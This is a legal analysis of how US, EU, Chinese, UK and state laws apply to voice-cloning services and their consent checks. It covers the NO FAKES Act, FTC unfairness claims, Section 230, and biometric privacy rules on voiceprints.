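The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill that would give every individual a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It defines a replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated version that is readily identifiable as the person. A clone too poor to recognise would fall outside the bill, even if the user made it from a stolen recording.

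The bill would make two kinds of conduct unlawful. One is making a replica available to the public without authorisation. The text the Senate Judiciary Committee approved doesn't make production alone unlawful, although Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the bill as covering people who "produce or distribute" a replica. Someone could clone a stranger's voice and keep the result on their own computer without breaking this rule. It is less clear whether using a cloned voice in a phone call to a single victim would count as making it available to the public.

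The other kind of unlawful conduct is supplying certain tools. A product or service would qualify in any of three ways:

- its primary design is to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals";
- it has only limited commercial use apart from that;
- the supplier markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

A general cloning service would probably escape the first two because it has many lawful customers and no specifically identified target. Its marketing carries more risk. An advertisement offering to clone "anyone's voice" names nobody, but the Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify's blog promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator", which names a specific person. The bill would apply only to conduct after its enactment.

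Under the bill's safe harbour, a provider whose product doesn't fit any of these descriptions would not be liable for replicas that its customers publish merely because it supplied the tool. The bill doesn't make this protection depend on a consent check, so a service that relied on a ticked box would have the same protection as one that verified every speaker.

#### What a provider would have to know

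Most cloning services would be liable only if they had "actual knowledge" that a replica or tool was of the unlawful kind, or wilfully avoided that knowledge. Websites that host users' uploads would instead be liable only if they had received a formal notice or court order, or wilfully avoided receiving one.

A service without a consent check may not count as wilfully blind, because courts have usually required more than a failure to check. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acting to avoid confirming it. A company that clones thousands of voices may suspect that some speakers didn't agree without suspecting this of any particular speaker. But if its software flagged two voices as different and it made the clone anyway, its own records would contain evidence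 against it. The knowledge standard could therefore give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against checking unless the company intends to act on the results.

The bill requires a licence from a living adult to be in writing, to be signed by that person, and to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The licence can last no more than ten years. The version introduced in May allowed an authorised representative to sign for a living adult, but the committee removed this option. Collective bargaining agreements that deal with digital replicas are exempt from these requirements.

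None of the recorded consent statements that providers use would meet these conditions on its own, because a recording is not a signed document and the statements don't say what the clone is for. Microsoft's separate written agreement between customer and speaker comes much closer to meeting them. The recording would still be useful as evidence that the right person took part.

The bill's most demanding identity check would apply to users who dispute the removal of a clip. A user could clone the voice in that clip just by ticking a box. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas. To dispute a removal, a user would have to send a counter-notice with a physical signature witnessed in person by a notary. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) traces the counter-notice procedure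 to copyright law.

#### Progress since June

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, says that Senator Ted Cruz objected on free speech grounds, although he had voted for the bill in committee. His concerns included satire and the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill since. If enacted, it will take effect 180 days later.

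Support for the bill extends well beyond performers. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists OpenAI and YouTube among the bill's backers. Opponents include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Writing for the foundation in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms. That criticism mostly concerns the removal of published clips, and the bill does little to regulate the step at which a service accepts a voice.

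Suppliers of voice cloning tools could still be liable under Tennessee law if the bill passed. The bill would override some state laws on replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve claims that existed on 2 January 2025, including claims against suppliers of software that can produce replicas.

### Weak checks as unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. It doesn't mention voices or consent, but it is broad enough that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use it against a provider with a weak consent check. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but states have similar laws, many of which allow private claims.

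A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The Consumer Federation of America applies each part of this test to Speechify. It says the injury includes fraud and damage to reputation, and that people whose voices others clone can't avoid it because they never use the service. The federation argues that better checks, such as a live confirmation or a requirement that the voice's owner submit verification from their own account, are feasible and affordable.

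The comparison of costs and benefits is the least developed of these steps. The federation considers the price of verification and the convenience of a quick sign-up, but not the honest customers whom a stricter check would reject. It also lists email confirmation among basic ways to verify identity, although an email address doesn't show who is speaking. Speechify has since added a voice comparison to its API, which supports the claim that such a check is commercially feasible.

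Deception requires a representation or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. The federation argues that a service that asks the user to read a script implies that it checks the reading. It similarly argues that the consent box creates a misleading impression of security.

The argument about the script is stronger, because having to read a particular passage gives someone more reason to think that it matters. A person who ticks a box knows that they are making a promise, but may not assume that anyone checks it.

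A service could avoid the deception claim by removing the consent script, which would leave speakers no better protected. Only the unfairness claim applies to a company that never said it checked for consent. If the FTC or a court accepted the unfairness claim, companies would have something close to a duty to verify consent, at least if they offer cloning to the general public.

The FTC's recent record gives providers some grounds for resisting a claim that they gave users the means to deceive others. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving its users the means to produce fake reviews, and obtained an order against the company. In December 2025 the FTC set that order aside, concluding that its complaint had not established a violation of Section 5. A cloning service could likewise argue that it sells a general tool with many honest uses. That argument would be weaker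 against a claim that the company misrepresented its own safeguards.

The federation also cites the ELVIS Act and digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State. These laws have their own tests of purpose, knowledge or intent, so claims under them don't depend on what the FTC considers unfair.

### The dispute over Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Speechify does not appear to have invoked it publicly, but the Consumer Federation of America argues that it wouldn't apply, because a cloning service creates content instead of merely hosting it and because the complaint targets the company's own design, marketing and safeguards.

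A provider can make a reasonable case for immunity under Section 230, because the user chooses the voice, uploads the recording and types every word. In Doe v. MySpace (2008), a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a claim that a social network should have done more to verify its users' ages. A cloning provider could argue that a claim over its failure to verify consent is similar, because it also faults a service for not checking what users submit.

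But MySpace carried messages that its users had written, whereas a cloning service generates new audio. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), another appeals court held that a service loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. In an impersonation scam, the service generates the voice that makes the user's lie believable. That looks like a material contribution, though a provider would reply that its software processes lawful and unlawful requests the same way. No appeals court appears to have decided the question for a voice generator.

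Two of the federation's other arguments are weaker. It points out that Section 230 lets states enforce laws consistent with it. But the same provision bars inconsistent state claims, so the argument works only if Section 230 doesn't cover the conduct. The federation also cites the exception for federal criminal law, which doesn't directly help a civil complaint.

Section 230 is less likely to block claims about a company's misleading statements, since the company itself wrote those statements. Section 230 also doesn't limit intellectual property law, but appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers state rights in a person's likeness. A claim under the ELVIS Act could therefore survive in one part of the country and fail in another. The U.S. Senate bill would avoid this problem by classifying its new right as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230.

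### Labels and consent outside the United States

A duty to label synthetic speech, which informs listeners, is separate from a duty to obtain consent, which protects the person whose voice is cloned. An audiobook clone authorised by the actor may still need a label, and labelling a clone of a stranger's voice does not supply the stranger's consent. Under the NO FAKES bill, a disclaimer would not be a defence for an unauthorised replica.

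| Place | Rule on consent | Rule on labels |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | None specific to cloning in the AI Act; national and data protection law apply | Providers mark synthetic audio; professional users disclose deepfakes |
| China | Providers prompt users to obtain the speaker's separate consent | Providers add notices and hidden labels |
| Denmark, as proposed in 2025 | Publishing a realistic imitation would require consent | EU rules |
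| United Kingdom | No general right in one's voice | No general duty |
| California | Prior consent for commercial use | Large providers add hidden markers and offer a detection tool |
| New York | Written consent for advertising and trade | Advertisers disclose some synthetic performers, but not in audio advertisements |

The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of its duties on synthetic content. An agreement that EU lawmakers reached in May 2026 gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. A provider could comply fully with this marking duty while cloning the voices of people who had never agreed. The separate duty to disclose deepfakes falls on those who use the software professionally, so it doesn't cover someone who clones a friend's voice for a private joke.

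Under China's "deep synthesis" rules, in force since January 2023, a provider that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. "Separate" means that the person agrees to this specific use, not through general terms. The provider could meet this duty with a notice on the upload page. The labelling duties now come from another set of rules, in force since September 2025.

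Chinese courts can also award damages when consent is missing. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings had been used to build a text-to-speech product. A company that owned the recordings had permitted their use, but the court held that owning recordings did not include permission to clone the voice in them. It ordered two companies to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) and excused others involved that it found were not at fault.

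The Danish government's proposal would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government originally planned for the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026. Because the proposal concerns publication, it would give the speaker a claim after a clone had appeared but would not require the service to check anything beforehand.

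No UK statute gives people a general right in their voice. A celebrity may be able to sue for passing off if a clone falsely suggests an endorsement, and performers have rights in recordings of their performances. Neither helps much when someone clones a private individual's voice from a voicemail. Data protection law covers more people and applies to both the service's handling of the recording and the finished clone.

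### When the check itself needs consent

A company that compares voices to verify consent to cloning may need separate consent for the comparison. Consent to cloning would not necessarily cover it, because the company is also using the voice to recognise a person. PatientDesk, for example, asks users to agree separately to the biometric comparison.

#### Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) expressly covers voiceprints. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Since August 2024, an electronic signature has been enough for the release. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data.

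The Act doesn't define "voiceprint", and courts generally distinguish it from an ordinary recording. A speaker embedding that a company computes to recognise someone is very likely a voiceprint. PatientDesk never stores its embeddings, which reduces the harm from a leak. But the Illinois duty begins with collection, so a company that keeps an embedding for half a second could still need the release.

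A spoken consent statement would not satisfy the law. OpenAI's, for example, permits the creation of a synthetic voice but mentions neither a voiceprint nor how long the company will keep it. A separate consent like PatientDesk's is the right approach if it is in writing and covers both points.

People can sue under the Act without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. The Act provides $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, each person can normally recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. A service that checked 10,000 Illinois customers without valid releases could owe between $10 million and $50 million.

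The check is most needed when a user uploads a stranger's recordings, signs the release and reads the challenge phrase. The service has to compute an embedding from the stranger's recordings to detect that the voices differ, and no wording of the release can supply the consent of a stranger who hasn't signed it. A service could reduce the legal risk by deleting the embedding at once and arguing that it never learned whose voice it was. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a claim under Illinois law by a man who didn't use Facebook, because the data Facebook computed from photographs of him could not identify him.

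That argument helps a voice blocklist much less, because a blocklist is meant to recognise particular people. The Illinois Act has no exception for public figures, and giving a speech on television doesn't count as the written release it requires. A federal judge in Illinois let claims go forward against Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet, even though the photographs were public. ElevenLabs hasn't said what data it stores for its no-go voices. If it stores voiceprints, a listed politician from Chicago could have a claim over a measure meant to protect them. Someone with little connection to Illinois probably couldn't sue, because the Act applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in the state.

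#### The EU and the United Kingdom

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies. The UK has kept nearly the same rule. For a user who is present, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given and specific to the voice comparison.

Consent may not be freely given if the user has no other way to get the service. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection regulators, has advised that voice assistants that identify users by voice should also offer an alternative without biometrics. By the same reasoning, a cloning service could let any user choose a signed agreement and a conversation with staff instead of a voice check. People who can't speak would need that option anyway.

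PatientDesk's separate request is close to what Article 9 requires, but as in Illinois, it can cover only the person who agrees. If the uploaded recordings contain someone else's voice, the service doesn't have that person's explicit consent. It could argue that it only tests whether the speaker is the user and never tries to find out who else it might be, but it is uncertain whether this takes the comparison outside Article 9.

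A blocklist is harder to justify. Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". A president's speeches are public, but a voiceprint is new data that someone else has computed from them. European regulators took a similar view of faces when they fined Clearview AI. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company's own election policy isn't enough.

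The safest solution is to ask people before adding them to the list. Many politicians and performers would presumably agree because the list protects them, and the service would also get good recordings to match against. However, anyone who didn't reply would be left unprotected. The GDPR also generally requires a company to inform people within a month of obtaining their data from another source. ElevenLabs can keep its list from the public, but if the GDPR applies to the list, the company would normally have to tell the people on it.

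### No accuracy standard for consent checks

No law discussed here sets a maximum error rate for consent checks or requires them to work on noisy or compressed audio. The rules on labeling synthetic audio do address robustness. The EU requires the marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. California requires hidden markers to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, also as far as is feasible. A large provider may therefore have to make its watermark withstand ordinary changes to the audio, but not the check that decides whether to make the clone at all.

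The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate and robust but gives no figure. It lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be. That exclusion probably covers comparing a consent reading with a voice sample, though it doesn't fit neatly because the service is testing whose recordings the user has uploaded.

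A voice blocklist, however, could count as remote identification, which the Act describes as recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their data with a reference database. A service that searches each upload for the voices of listed politicians does something very similar, though lawmakers were plainly thinking more of cameras in public places than of uploaded voice samples. If regulators agreed that the blocklist counts, the provider would have to document its accuracy and make it resilient to errors. Under the May agreement, these duties won't apply until December 2027.

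In the United States, the FTC has come closest to a robustness standard through individual cases. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition unfairly, partly because the company had not tested the system's accuracy and had used poor-quality images. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The case concerned shoppers wrongly flagged as shoplifters, and the order binds only Rite Aid. But the same reasoning could apply to a provider that never tested its voice comparison on the kind of audio its customers send.

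If a provider advertises how well its consent check works, the FTC also expects it to have evidence for the claim. In December 2024 the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, alleging in part that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that photographs or videos couldn't fool its system. Speechify makes a similar claim, that its new check proves consent, without publishing error rates.
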